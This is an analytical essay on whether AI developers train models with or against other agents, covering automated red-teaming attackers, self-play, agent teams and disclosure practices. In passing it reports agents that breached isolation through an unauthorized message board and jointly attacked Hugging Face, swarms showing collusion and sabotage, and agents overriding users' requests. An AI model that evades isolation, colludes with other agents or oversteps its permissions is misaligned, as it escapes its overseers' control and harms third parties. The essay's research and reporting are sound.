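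OpenAI has been vaguer about its next generation. In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits "new robustness safety training techniques" for better resistance to jailbreaks and mentions testing with its latest internal attackers. These techniques could include self-play, but that wording is not evidence that they do.

### Competing or resisting

The attacker in these arrangements learns to compete. It looks for its opponent's weaknesses, tailors its approach and tries again. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, calls the model "extremely persistent" once it has discovered an attack. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent real attackers from using these skills.

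The product learns a much narrower skill, which is to notice that a piece of text has no authority, ignore it and finish the user's task. It can't gain by bargaining with the attacker, deceiving it or striking back. Even fully competitive rewards, as in Self-RedTeam, don't by themselves teach a model to behave competitively, because the defender usually wins by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

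Using separate models keeps the attacker's skills out of the defender. Self-RedTeam trains both roles into the same weights, so releasing the defender also releases the attacker. As with the debate critic, habits from the attacking role could also appear in ordinary use.

A model trained only to resist attacks practices ignoring instructions in tool outputs and messages, so it might also ignore a legitimate request from another company's agent. OpenAI's checks for excessive refusals would detect this only if they included such requests.

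## What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta have disclosed

The GPT-Red paper is unusually detailed for a company that keeps its model weights private. Such companies mostly describe training in system cards, launch posts, job advertisements and remarks to journalists, often in only a few sentences. These descriptions fall into three categories. In a direct statement, the developer says that it trained a model with or against other agents. In a compatible statement, the developer mentions something that may or may not involve other agents, such as "agentic environments". "No mention" means that the developer describes the training without mentioning other agents.

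### OpenAI's GPT-6 models

The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only two substantive paragraphs. OpenAI writes that it filtered a diverse collection of data, and that RL teaches its models to reason at length before answering, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. The paragraph on RL covers OpenAI's reasoning models as a group, and the section doesn't mention environments or other agents.

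In a later section, on prompt injection, OpenAI states directly that Astra "continues to scale our GPT‑Red approach", meaning adversarial training with an automated red-teaming agent. This may explain the vague reference to new safety techniques in the card's overview. The card's training section doesn't mention the approach, so a training section that mentions no other agents is very weak evidence that none were used.

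It is unclear from the passage whether the attacker was still learning while Astra trained. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red after GPT-Red had finished training. For one of Astra's jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, which implies that it had used other attackers to generate that data. Those attackers could have supplied a stored collection of attacks or kept adapting to Astra.

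In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, RL and alignment, along with "targeted training for professional environments". Such an environment might include a simulated client, or it might be just a folder of files and a scoring program. OpenAI could have used simulated users to train some of the improvements, such as asking a focused question when the answer could change the outcome and accepting new requirements without losing track of the original request. But it could also have trained these behaviors with recorded conversations, so the post doesn't establish whether it used simulated users.

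OpenAI also said that Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). "Supervising" could mean grading answers, watching for cheating or managing the training run. The supervisors would be acting models only if they stepped in during a task, for instance by criticizing a draft that Astra then had to revise.

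OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the company trained the model to make clearer and better-designed slides, spreadsheets and documents, which describes the goal of the training but not the method.

### Anthropic advertises for someone to train groups

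Anthropic's most direct statement is in a job advertisement for a *Staff+ Research Scientist, Multi-Agent*. One sample project is to build RL environments "to train groups of Claudes how to solve problems together efficiently". Anthropic calls training Claude to work well and safely in large groups "a challenging new area of reinforcement learning". It wants candidates who appreciate incentives and mechanism design, the study of rules that lead parties with their own interests to a good joint result.

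Mechanism design matters mainly when several agents learn and have to share credit. If only an orchestrator learns, its frozen subagents don't respond to incentives. The wording is therefore weak evidence of co-training, although training in an environment "for groups" could still update only one member.

In an earlier version of the advertisement, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Agents*, most of the sample projects concern tests and harnesses (a harness is the software that gives an agent its tools, memory and instructions), and one is fine-tuning Claude. Experience with large-scale RL or multi-agent systems is optional in that version, but both are among the main criteria in the later one. Anthropic seems to have moved from building software for teams toward training models to work in them.

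The advertisement is good evidence of a research programme, but it describes what a new employee would do and names no version of Claude, so it is poor evidence about any released model. Anthropic may have built such environments before it advertised, or it may have been hiring someone to start building them.

Anthropic has also advertised a role on a team called Universes, which builds "long-horizon, ultra-realistic agentic training environments". This is compatible with multi-agent training but doesn't establish it. A realistic workplace has colleagues and customers, and a language model would be the obvious choice to play them, but a long programming job can also be realistic with only one agent.

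The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists multi-agent orchestration among the abilities that Anthropic tested. Anthropic presumably wants to improve this skill, but it could do so through better general training as well as through multi-agent training.

### Google, xAI and Meta

Google has said it trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks found by automated attackers, which is its clearest statement about a released model. Google DeepMind's debate experiment and Meta's self-play papers are research and don't show how either company trains its current products.

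In the table, "not assessed" again means no claim either way. It applies to Google's Gemini 4, the newest Grok and Muse models from xAI and Meta, and the system cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

| Model | Where the statement appears | What the developer says about training | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | System card, training section | RL teaches the model to reason | No mention |
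| GPT-6 Astra | System card, prompt-injection section | Adversarial training with an automated attacker | Direct |
| GPT-6 Astra | Launch post | RL, and training for professional environments | Compatible |
| GPT-6 Astra | Remark reported by Axios | Other models helped to supervise training | Compatible |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Launch post | Training for better slides, spreadsheets and documents | Not assessed |
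| Unspecified Claude models | Job advertisement | RL environments for groups of Claudes | Direct, but about planned work |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | System cards | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Gemini 4, newest Grok and Muse | System or model cards | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Of the models in the table, only Astra has a direct statement about its training, which concerns attacks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in these passages that it trained a named model to cooperate, negotiate or compete for a prize.

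### Agent teams as products

Both companies have meanwhile been selling systems in which many agents work together. Anthropic's 2025 Research feature has a lead agent that divides a question among subagents, which search in parallel and report back. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* explains the design. According to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, a German article on that account, the team of agents beat a single agent by more than 90% in internal tests. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic attributed most of the gain to this extra computation. Anthropic considered teams less suitable for work in which every step depends on the others, as it often does in programming.

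Within a year, however, Anthropic had added teams of agents to its coding tool, Claude Code. The feature was available by February 5, 2026, but users had to switch it on in their settings. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how a lead agent assigns work to several teammates, which research, debug and build in parallel while coordinating with one another.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini tested how far this could go by having 16 agents write a compiler. They produced 100,000 lines of code that can compile Linux for three kinds of processor. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000.

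The teams then grew much larger. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents began writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and finished in eleven days. Anthropic reports that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents that did the same with an early version of Fable 5.2. That team took 30 hours, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

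The larger team was about nine times as fast, but it probably used more agent-hours in total. If all 1,000 agents were active throughout, they used 30,000 agent-hours. The earlier team would have needed about 114 agents running continuously for eleven days to match that.

Fable 5.2 also coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The subagents wrote, tested and reviewed the code. Mediasat reports that the system boots on a laptop and has a windowed interface, a login screen and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* adds that the system has built-in Claude functions.

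Smaller teams can save money, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes two that Anthropic recommends. When Fable 5 plans the work and cheaper Sonnet 5 agents carry it out, the team reaches 96% of Fable 5's score on the research test BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. When Sonnet 5 does the work and gets advice from Fable 5, usually once per task, it reaches about 92% of Fable 5's score on a programming test at 63% of the cost.

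The newsletter Natural20, citing Fable 5's system card, reports that a multi-agent version scored 93.3% on BrowseComp, higher than any single-agent version. Its subagents worked asynchronously, so the lead agent did not have to wait for them.

OpenAI's main product of this kind is dots, always-on agents that each work for one person, in a space they can share with that person's teammates. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card explaining that dots run on Astra and use "existing model and agent capabilities". This suggests OpenAI launched dots without training a special model for them. Astra may already have been trained with other agents, so the appendix doesn't establish how it acquired those capabilities.

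### Other ways to get a good team

A model may be able to direct 1,000 agents because it was trained to do so. There are at least three other possible explanations, and more than one can apply.

Prompt design was a decisive factor in Anthropic's 2025 multi-agent system, according to t3n. The lead agent had to give each subagent a clear goal, an exact task description and definite limits. Otherwise the subagents duplicated one another's work or got lost in details. Anthropic also had an agent test and rewrite the tool descriptions, which made tool use 40% more efficient. None of this changes the model's weights. But an article about engineering might leave out relevant training, so the emphasis on prompts doesn't rule it out.

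A model can also learn to work with subagents through ordinary practice with tools. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a well-defined request and a well-defined result. Asking a subagent for a company's revenue is much like querying a search engine. In both cases the model has to say what it wants, judge what comes back and decide what to do next, and it can practise all of this without other agents.

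The software around the team can also do much of the coordinating. Suppose an operating system has 1,000 parts, each part is right 99% of the time, and all of them must be right. The chance of success is about 1 in 23,000. If tests catch 99% of the faulty parts and the team repairs every fault they catch, the chance rises to 90%, even though the agents are no better at writing the parts or working together.

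Formal proofs suit this approach especially well, because the proof checker Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. For the first Fermat proof, Anthropic used Prove2Me, a platform that stores the statement of each theorem separately from its proof, so one agent can rely on a statement while another is still proving it. The platform also keeps a plain-language description of each statement, so agents can find and reuse one another's results. Software like this removes much of the need for agents to discuss their work.

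Agents may also coordinate when nobody wants them to. UA.News' *Anthropic study points to ethical risks of AI agent teams* mentions an analysis by the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents made contact through an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Once there was a way to attack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active joined in. So agents can coordinate on a large scale without a harness designed for it, though these agents' earlier training may have contributed.

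OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation after the Hugging Face incident. If agents made contact in this way during RL, a run designed for single agents would accidentally become multi-agent, and an accurate description of the planned environments would not include this.

### The case for training

Moonshot's experience is the best reason to think these explanations are not enough. Moonshot gave Kimi K2.5 temporary bonuses for delegating because it feared RL would otherwise teach the model to work alone. If that fear was justified, a company that wants a model to lead a team has a reason to train it specifically for that role. But Moonshot hasn't published a test of whether the fear was justified, and a stronger model may be better at delegating to begin with.

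The team behind the first Fermat run used a platform designed for proofs, whereas the second, according to Martin, used general tools, a shared database and layered safety controls. If the software became less specialized, the agents may have been doing more of the coordinating themselves. That could be because they were trained in groups, or because each agent got better at planning and at reading other agents' notes.

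The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 scored 35% on a Fermat test with the largest team size, compared with 21% for the best earlier Claude model. Here too, the improvement could come from training for teamwork or from better mathematical ability.

Even if Anthropic did train Claude in groups, it is very unlikely to have used many rollouts as long as the first Fermat proof, which took about six billion output tokens. RL needs many attempts, and 1,000 attempts of that length would take six trillion tokens, or $240 million at Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's own costs would be lower, but training with smaller teams and shorter tasks would still be far cheaper. Most of Fable 5.2's skill with 1,000 agents must therefore have generalized from training in small teams or as a single agent.

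### Good managers, poor colleagues

Current models have uneven abilities. Anthropic's researchers found that agents struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Their experiments with swarms of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. It introduced four simulated settings in which several users share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and setting, agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

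Designating a leader and stating priorities clearly improved results when agents shared a budget. When agents ordered food, blocking them from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning them did. Simple changes to instructions and software can therefore fix some failures between peer agents, just as they can improve delegation.

A study from Emory and Stanford universities, summarized by UA.News, found that teams of agents consistently did worse than their strongest member, even when told who it was. The agents looked for a compromise between the expert and everyone else instead of using the expert's answer, and larger teams did worse than smaller ones. MAPoRL penalizes agents for a closely related fault, giving in to mistaken partners.

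Fable 5.2 also seems to negotiate poorly. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business, it paid 40% more for its stock, according to test results quoted by thezvi. Training against rival traders ought to make a model better at negotiating. But Fable 5.2 identified the simulation as a test and some of the other parties as possibly fake, so its behavior there may not reflect its ability.

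Together, these results suggest that developers have trained models much more to use tools, and perhaps to manage helpers, than to negotiate or work as equal partners. The results would look the same if Anthropic or OpenAI had tried training models together as peers and found that it didn't work well, or had started too recently to affect these models. But they are evidence against the idea that extensive, successful training among peers produced today's agent teams.

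Delegation is not always an advantage. In October 2026, Anthropic published *エージェントの構築* ("Building agents"), which includes advice for programmers on when to use fewer subagents and move their work back into the main agent. A well-trained orchestrator would need to work alone when delegation doesn't help, so the number of subagents a model launches is a poor measure of its skill.

### What would show that teamwork was trained

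A high team score is not enough, because several agents can succeed more often than one without working together at all. Suppose that four agents try a problem separately and a checker accepts any correct answer. If each succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of the four succeeds 59% of the time. The table compares this baseline with invented scores for agents that can communicate:

| Model | One agent | Four agents, no contact | Four agents as a team |
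|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 59% | 62% |
| New model, better only at working alone | 40% | 87% | 89% |
| New model, better only at teamwork | 20% | 59% | 80% |

Both new models have much better team scores than the older one. In the second row, nearly all the improvement comes from individual skill, and the team scores only 2 points higher than four agents with no contact. In the third row, the team scores 21 points higher. The effect of teamwork is the difference between the last two columns, and none of the results for Claude teams described above include that comparison.

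Even a large difference would not show that training produced the teamwork, since a better prompt could have the same effect. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would again need to compare two versions of a model that differ only in team training, with the same helpers, prompts, tools and token budget, and only the developer has the version without it.

Outsiders can run weaker tests, such as giving a model a tool for launching subagents, with no advice on how to use it, and seeing whether it delegates sensibly from the start. If it does, the prompt can't be the explanation, but the model might have learned the skill from human writing about management or from practice with other tools.

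They could also test for co-training by replacing a model's teammates with another company's model that does equally well alone. Agents that have learned together may develop conventions that other agents don't share, as self-play agents did in Diplomacy, so a sharp drop in the team's score would be a sign of co-training. But some drop is likely even without co-training, because two copies of one model share habits from having the same weights. And if the developer trained its model with many different partners, which is the better method, the score might not drop.

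## What researchers say and what the market suggests

Only a developer can compare a model trained in teams with the same model trained alone, so outsiders depend partly on what researchers are willing to say in interviews. In late 2025, three well-known researchers described self-play as too narrow or as still missing from language models, but by September 2026 one of them was saying that OpenAI trains some of its models in groups.

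### Sutskever's two views of self-play

In 2017, Ilya Sutskever thought self-play might improve agents without limit. In a talk that year, he drew on human evolution. Once early humans lived in complex groups, each one's main threat was other humans, so a little more intelligence was always an advantage. He made the same case for machines in an email that became public in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. However capable an agent becomes, opponents of similar ability continue to challenge it. Simple rules can then produce very complex strategies, which Sutskever called getting "something out of nothing".

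His estimate was much lower by November 2025. In the podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel asked why there were no public proposals of this kind working with language models. Sutskever said self-play had interested him because it could create models from computation alone, which matters if data is the bottleneck. But he considered the older form, in which agents compete, "too narrow", good for "negotiation, conflict, certain social skills, strategizing". He thought self-play was now being used in a different form, in debate, prover-verifier training and judges with an incentive to find mistakes.

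The premise of the question was too strong unless "working" means improving a frontier model, since Absolute Zero and SPIRAL had both appeared earlier that year. Sutskever's answer is limited evidence about products because he had left OpenAI in 2024 to start his own company, and he qualified his remark that people are using these adversarial methods with "I believe".

Self-play could be "too narrow" because a game rewards only the skills needed to win it. In SPIRAL, practice at a three-card poker game raised mathematics scores, which seems to count against this view, but the gains were small in models that already had post-training. A newer experiment fits Sutskever's view better. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three games in which players talk, coordinate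 with teammates and work out who has which hidden role. Imitation training and RL together raised its win rate against a much stronger Gemma model from 33% to 81%. On three other social games, the win rate rose only from 39% to 54%, so most of the improvement did not carry over even to related games.

The narrowness of self-play is a good reason not to expect it to make a model better at chemistry. But the skills on Sutskever's list are social, so self-play could still affect a model's social behavior. A short run could change how a model negotiates without changing any score that a developer advertises.

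Sutskever also suggested that competition could lead agents to try different approaches when they work on the same problem and can see what the others are trying. Suppose ten agents compete for a prize that the successful ones share. An obvious method has a 60% chance of working, and it works either for everyone who uses it or for no one. An unusual method has an independent 30% chance of working. If all ten agents use the obvious method, each has an expected share of 6% of the prize. If one switches to the unusual method, its expected share rises to about 14%. But competition isn't necessary to encourage this. The switch also raises the chance that at least one agent solves the problem from 60% to 72%, so a reward shared by the whole team would favor it too.

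### Why Go may be a misleading example

Noam Brown, who worked on the Diplomacy program CICERO, joined OpenAI in 2023 and was leading a multi-agent team there by June 2025. In an interview that month, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said the team was interested in both cooperation and competition. He argued that people today are anatomically the same as cave dwellers, but can build semiconductors and nuclear reactors because billions of people cooperated and competed over thousands of years to build up a civilization. He called current AIs "the cavemen of AI" and expected that billions of them, interacting over a long period, could achieve far more.

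The analogy with human civilization supports letting agents build on one another's work more clearly than training them together. Civilization grew while human anatomy stayed the same, which is closer to models with fixed weights adding to a shared store of knowledge. Brown declined to say what his team was doing, and said only that much of the earlier multi-agent research had relied on hand-designed methods that would not scale.

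He spoke more openly about why people expect self-play to come next. AlphaGo first learned from human games, then used extensive search while playing, and its successors improved through self-play. For language models, pretraining corresponds to the first step and long reasoning to the second. People may therefore conclude that self-play is the third and that superintelligence will follow.

Brown objects that self-play reliably leads to an unbeatable strategy only in two-player zero-sum (purely competitive) games like Go, where players also want such a strategy. In other settings it can produce "really weird behavior". For example, a model rewarded for setting mathematics problems that another model can't solve could just ask it to multiply 30-digit numbers, which is hard for a language model but not interesting.

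The reward rules in the small-model experiments solve only part of this problem. R-Zero rewards its setter most when the solver succeeds half the time. If the solver gets half of its 30-digit multiplications right, the setter receives the maximum reward for posing more of them. A rule based on difficulty can find problems at the right level, but someone still has to decide which problems are worth learning to solve. When the interviewers asked Brown what the new objective should be, he said many people were thinking about it.

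He still held this view in October 2025, when he said in a lecture at Berkeley that people's intuitions about self-play are "overfit" to games like Go and chess, according to the notes in *Lecture 06* (2025). The notes compare AlphaGo's three steps with those of language models, and next to self-play they say that language models "don't have that piece yet". The same month, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, told Patel that he saw no equivalent of self-play for language models yet, though he expected one, perhaps with one model writing problems for another to solve.

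Brown's view is stronger evidence about OpenAI, because he worked there. The company had already tried self-play in its prover-verifier games, published the year before, so he presumably meant that nothing had yet raised general ability the way self-play did in Go.

Brown also said that OpenAI tries to reproduce interesting academic papers internally, and that many promising results fail at larger scale or fail to replicate. That makes it more likely that OpenAI tested methods like Absolute Zero. If it did, they may never have led to a product because they failed in one of these ways.

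### A bargain with too many solutions

A small bargaining game shows what goes wrong outside zero-sum games. Two players divide $100, and each names a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to $100 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. If one player demands $80 and the other demands $20, neither can get more by changing only their own demand, so the 80–20 split is stable. A 50–50 split is also stable, as is any other division that uses the full $100.

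The starting habits of the players determine which division self-play reaches. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each player demand either $80 or $20. A demand for $20 always succeeds, while a demand for $80 succeeds only if the other player asks for $20. If the other player demands $80 with probability p, then

average from demanding $80 = 80 × (1 − p)

average from demanding $20 = 20

Demanding $20 earns more on average than demanding $80 when p, the chance that the other player demands $80, is above 75%. Suppose that the first player starts out demanding $80 in 80% of games and the second does so in 60%. The second player earns an average of $16 by demanding $80 and $20 by demanding $20, so training makes it demand $80 less often. The first player earns an average of $32 by demanding $80, so training makes it do so more often. Eventually the first player gets $80 and the second gets $20.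 If their starting rates were swapped, the second player would get the $80 instead.

Call these two training runs A and B. Each run produces a pair that divides the whole $100 without waste, and by its own scores each pair is perfectly trained. The trouble starts when the players meet someone new:

| First player | Second player | Demands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From run A | From run A | 80 and 20 | 80 and 20 |
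| From run B | From run B | 20 and 80 | 20 and 80 |
| From run A | From run B | 80 and 80 | Nothing for either |
| From run B | From run A | 20 and 20 | 20 each, 60 wasted |
| From run A | A person who wants half | 80 and 50 | Nothing for either |
| A person who wants half | From run A | 50 and 20 | 50 and 20, 30 wasted |

This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because every equilibrium gives the first player the same average result, and an equilibrium strategy from one run is still unbeatable against a player from any other. AlphaZero therefore didn't need to match its opponent's equilibrium. In Diplomacy, however, Brown found that a program has to adapt to the people it plays with. He said that if everyone else is speaking French, you don't want to keep talking in English.

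A language model has an advantage over AlphaZero here because it starts with human habits. If both players begin by asking for half, anyone who asks for more gets nothing and anyone who asks for less gets less, so self-play would leave the custom in place. A penalty for drifting from the starting model would also help preserve it. The danger is greater where human writing offers no settled custom, such as how two companies' agents should divide time on a shared computer.

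### OpenAI starts training agents in groups

By September 2026 Brown was willing to say more. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, he said that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message one another and encourages them to achieve objectives together. This is the most direct statement so far that a closed developer trains its models to cooperate. He was describing training that had already happened, while Anthropic's job advertisement described work that a new employee would do.

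His account also helps explain the attack on Hugging Face in July, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents divided the work among themselves without being told to. Understanding AI attributes these habits to the new training. In a Chinese summary of one of his interviews, 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, Brown blames the models' misaligned values rather than the multi-agent design, because agents that cooperate well can also pursue the wrong reward together. Brown works on multi-agent systems, so he isn't a neutral judge. The two explanations are compatible, since training could have taught the agents to cooperate and misaligned values could have determined their goal.

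Brown said cooperation was "a very difficult thing to train". OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning, and they seemed to tend to work by themselves. This gives some independent support to Moonshot's worry that ordinary RL would teach Kimi K2.5 not to delegate.

In the interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Brown describes teams as a way to use more computation on a problem when a single agent would take too long. A team is less efficient than a single agent because no member has all the context, but it is faster. That purpose calls for shared goals and gives OpenAI no particular reason to make its agents compete, which suggests that it trains them to cooperate.

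Brown says this training happens "sometimes" but doesn't say how much of it there is. He also doesn't say whether the other agents learn, so this may be multi-agent training only in the loose sense, and he doesn't link it to a particular released model.

After 10,000 agents produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, Brown gave multi-agent work less than 10% of the credit and the strength of the underlying model most of it. That figure is a judgment about how much the team of agents added on one problem, not an estimate of how much of the model's training involved other agents.

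John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, has said less about the question. In December 2025 he appeared on a podcast by Cursor (2025), a maker of coding tools. The episode notes list the co-training of generators and verifiers as a topic, and a summary on daily.dev adds multi-agent training in games. Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a September 2026 discussion with Schulman, has chapters on RL for long tasks and on why RL works so well, but none on self-play. Schulman evidently finds these methods worth discussing, but that isn't evidence that Thinking Machines or anyone else uses them.

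### What the market shows

What developers buy also gives some evidence of how they train their models. Scale AI, a data company that helps Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models, says that more than half of its training work involves RL. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) quotes the company's head of product for agents and RL environments as saying that the share was probably under a quarter six months earlier. The article's example, which includes no second agent, is a simulated banking website where trainers build nearly every step a model might take and then let the model act freely.

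The figure covers Scale's own work, not its customers' computation. It would also miss much of the training in question, because a developer needs little from a supplier to do self-play. The opponent is a copy of the developer's own model, and the rules of a game may take a few lines of code, so the developer could move a large part of its RL to self-play without buying more environments. Conversely, a purchased environment might include a simulated user without anyone mentioning it.

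Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams producing new RL environments. Citing talk on Twitter, he also said that developers were now spending more computation on RL than on pretraining. The proportion can vary widely, since DeepSeek's figure for V3.2 was a little over 10% of the computation used for pretraining. Multi-agent training can also grow along with RL without any change in a developer's mix of RL tasks. Suppose that multi-agent tasks use a steady 4% of a developer's RL computation, and that RL grows from 10% to 50% of all its training computation. Multi-agent training then grows from 0.4% to 2% of the total.

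The kind of environment that developers pay for is more informative. In his essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel writes that AI companies spend billions of dollars on RL environments and are betting on millions of checkable tasks. He argues that a task must also be replayable, so that a thousand copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. A learning opponent makes that harder, because if it improves between two attempts, the second may score lower even though the model played better. Replayability therefore favors frozen opponents, but developers can still co-train an opponent by holding it fixed during each batch of attempts and updating it afterward.

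Patel's argument also suggests a reason to use simulated opponents. His examples of work that no one can replay include winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election, which both depend on what other people do. A company can't rerun a real election, but it can simulate a thousand campaigns against copies of its own model. What the model learns may well not carry over to real voters, for the reasons the bargaining game illustrates.

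Hiring is an early but imprecise sign of multi-agent training. OpenAI had a multi-agent team by June 2025, but Brown did not describe what it trained until 15 months later. Judging by that case, Anthropic's advertisement for someone to train groups of Claudes could come well before any public account of the results. It could also have appeared long after the training began.

### Can behavior reveal training?

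During the Hugging Face attack, some agents made sacrifices to advance the larger cause and called themselves a "collective" or a "swarm". They could have learned this behavior from training in groups or from imitating human writing. If a whole team shares one reward, an agent can earn more by giving up its own progress to help the others, and RL will make that choice more common. But human writing is also full of soldiers, rebels and teammates who make such sacrifices, so a model could have learned to do the same without group training.

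The mathematics of RL shows why the finished behavior can't settle the matter. Under the update rule given earlier for SPIN, ideal training multiplies an action's old probability by exp(reward/c), where c is the weight of the drift penalty. For a choice between sacrificing and not sacrificing, this gives

odds of sacrifice after RL = odds before RL × exp(Δ/c)

Here Δ is the extra reward that sacrifice earns, and it is negative if sacrifice costs reward. Three quite different histories can then lead to the same result:

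| Sacrifices before RL | Reward advantage, Δ/c | Sacrifices after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 50% |
| 5% of the time | +2.94 | 50% |
| 90% of the time | −2.20 | 50% |

The first model learned the behavior entirely from imitation. RL selected for it in the second model and discouraged it in the third, which had started out even more inclined to it. All three finished models behave the same way, so testing them can't reveal these differences. Testing the versions from before RL would distinguish them, but closed developers don't publish those versions. He and colleagues could measure what their training added because they had the model from before and after.

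Imitation alone may explain much strategic play. *‘MARL’ directory*, a reading list on the website of the writer Gwern, includes a 2026 study by Payne of frontier models in simulated nuclear crises, whose title describes their reasoning as sophisticated. None of the developers' accounts described above mentions training on nuclear standoffs, but historians, strategists and novelists have written about them at length. A model that reasons well and has read all this could play a tense crisis convincingly without having faced another agent in training. However, when He and colleagues used prompting and similar methods, which leave the weights unchanged, their small model's win rate rose by only about 6 points, so what a model has read does not always lead to skilled play.

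An agent's behavior in a group can also come from the group itself. Understanding AI warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink, and an agent that sees a teammate cheat might do the same, whatever its own training rewarded. Such copying would make a large group less informative about what training rewarded than its size suggests. If one agent cheats and a hundred copy it, an observer learns only about the first agent's tendencies and the others' readiness to copy. That readiness could come from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue whatever pattern it sees, or from RL in teams whose members were usually worth following.

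A model's failures at working with other agents are probably better evidence of how it was trained than its successes. If a model loses track of its reasoning whenever another agent sends it a message, it has probably had little successful training with other agents, and Brown's description of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models fits this pattern. A model that handles messages well may have trained with other agents or may just be more capable in general. Brown's main explanation for why OpenAI's agents eventually learned to work together was that they had become more capable in general.

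## How much can be inferred from what developers leave out

A finished model's behavior rarely shows how its developer trained it, and most developers don't mention co-training or competitive rewards when they describe their training. How much this omission implies depends on how much those developers normally disclose.

### What developers disclose about training

The most systematic measure of what developers disclose is a yearly index that scores the makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources and methods used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers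 compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, and every company had a chance to respond.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, close to the 2023 average of 37. That comparison exaggerates the decline, because 55 of the indicators were new, only 9 were unchanged, and the list of companies was different. Comparisons of one company over time are more reliable. Meta had described the stages and objectives of training for an earlier model but did not for Llama 4. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

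The average company earned 9 of the 34 points for resources and methods, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most 3 each. Two of the indicators in this category measure whether the developer lists every stage of training and whether it explains the objective of each stage. About half the companies disclosed this information, fewer than in earlier editions.

OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on both. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI responded on stages by citing a remark about increasing the scale of RL for o3. In CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic says of Claude 4 that each stage has "numerous objectives that we do not exhaustively list out".

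Even a perfect score would not show whether a developer uses co-training. The index's sample answer lists five stages: pretraining, imitation of good answers, RL from human feedback, fine-tuning for particular fields, and safety training. A developer could give that list and earn the point even if it co-trained rival models in any of the last three stages. IBM earned all 34 points for resources and methods, but its score doesn't show whether it ever trained its model against an opponent that was also learning.

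OpenAI and Anthropic each met 80% of the indicators on safeguards built into the model, but none of those on computation. This greater openness about safety may be why OpenAI's fullest account of co-training is about resistance to attacks. OpenAI would have had less reason to publish the details if it had used the same method to improve negotiation.

### What the law requires

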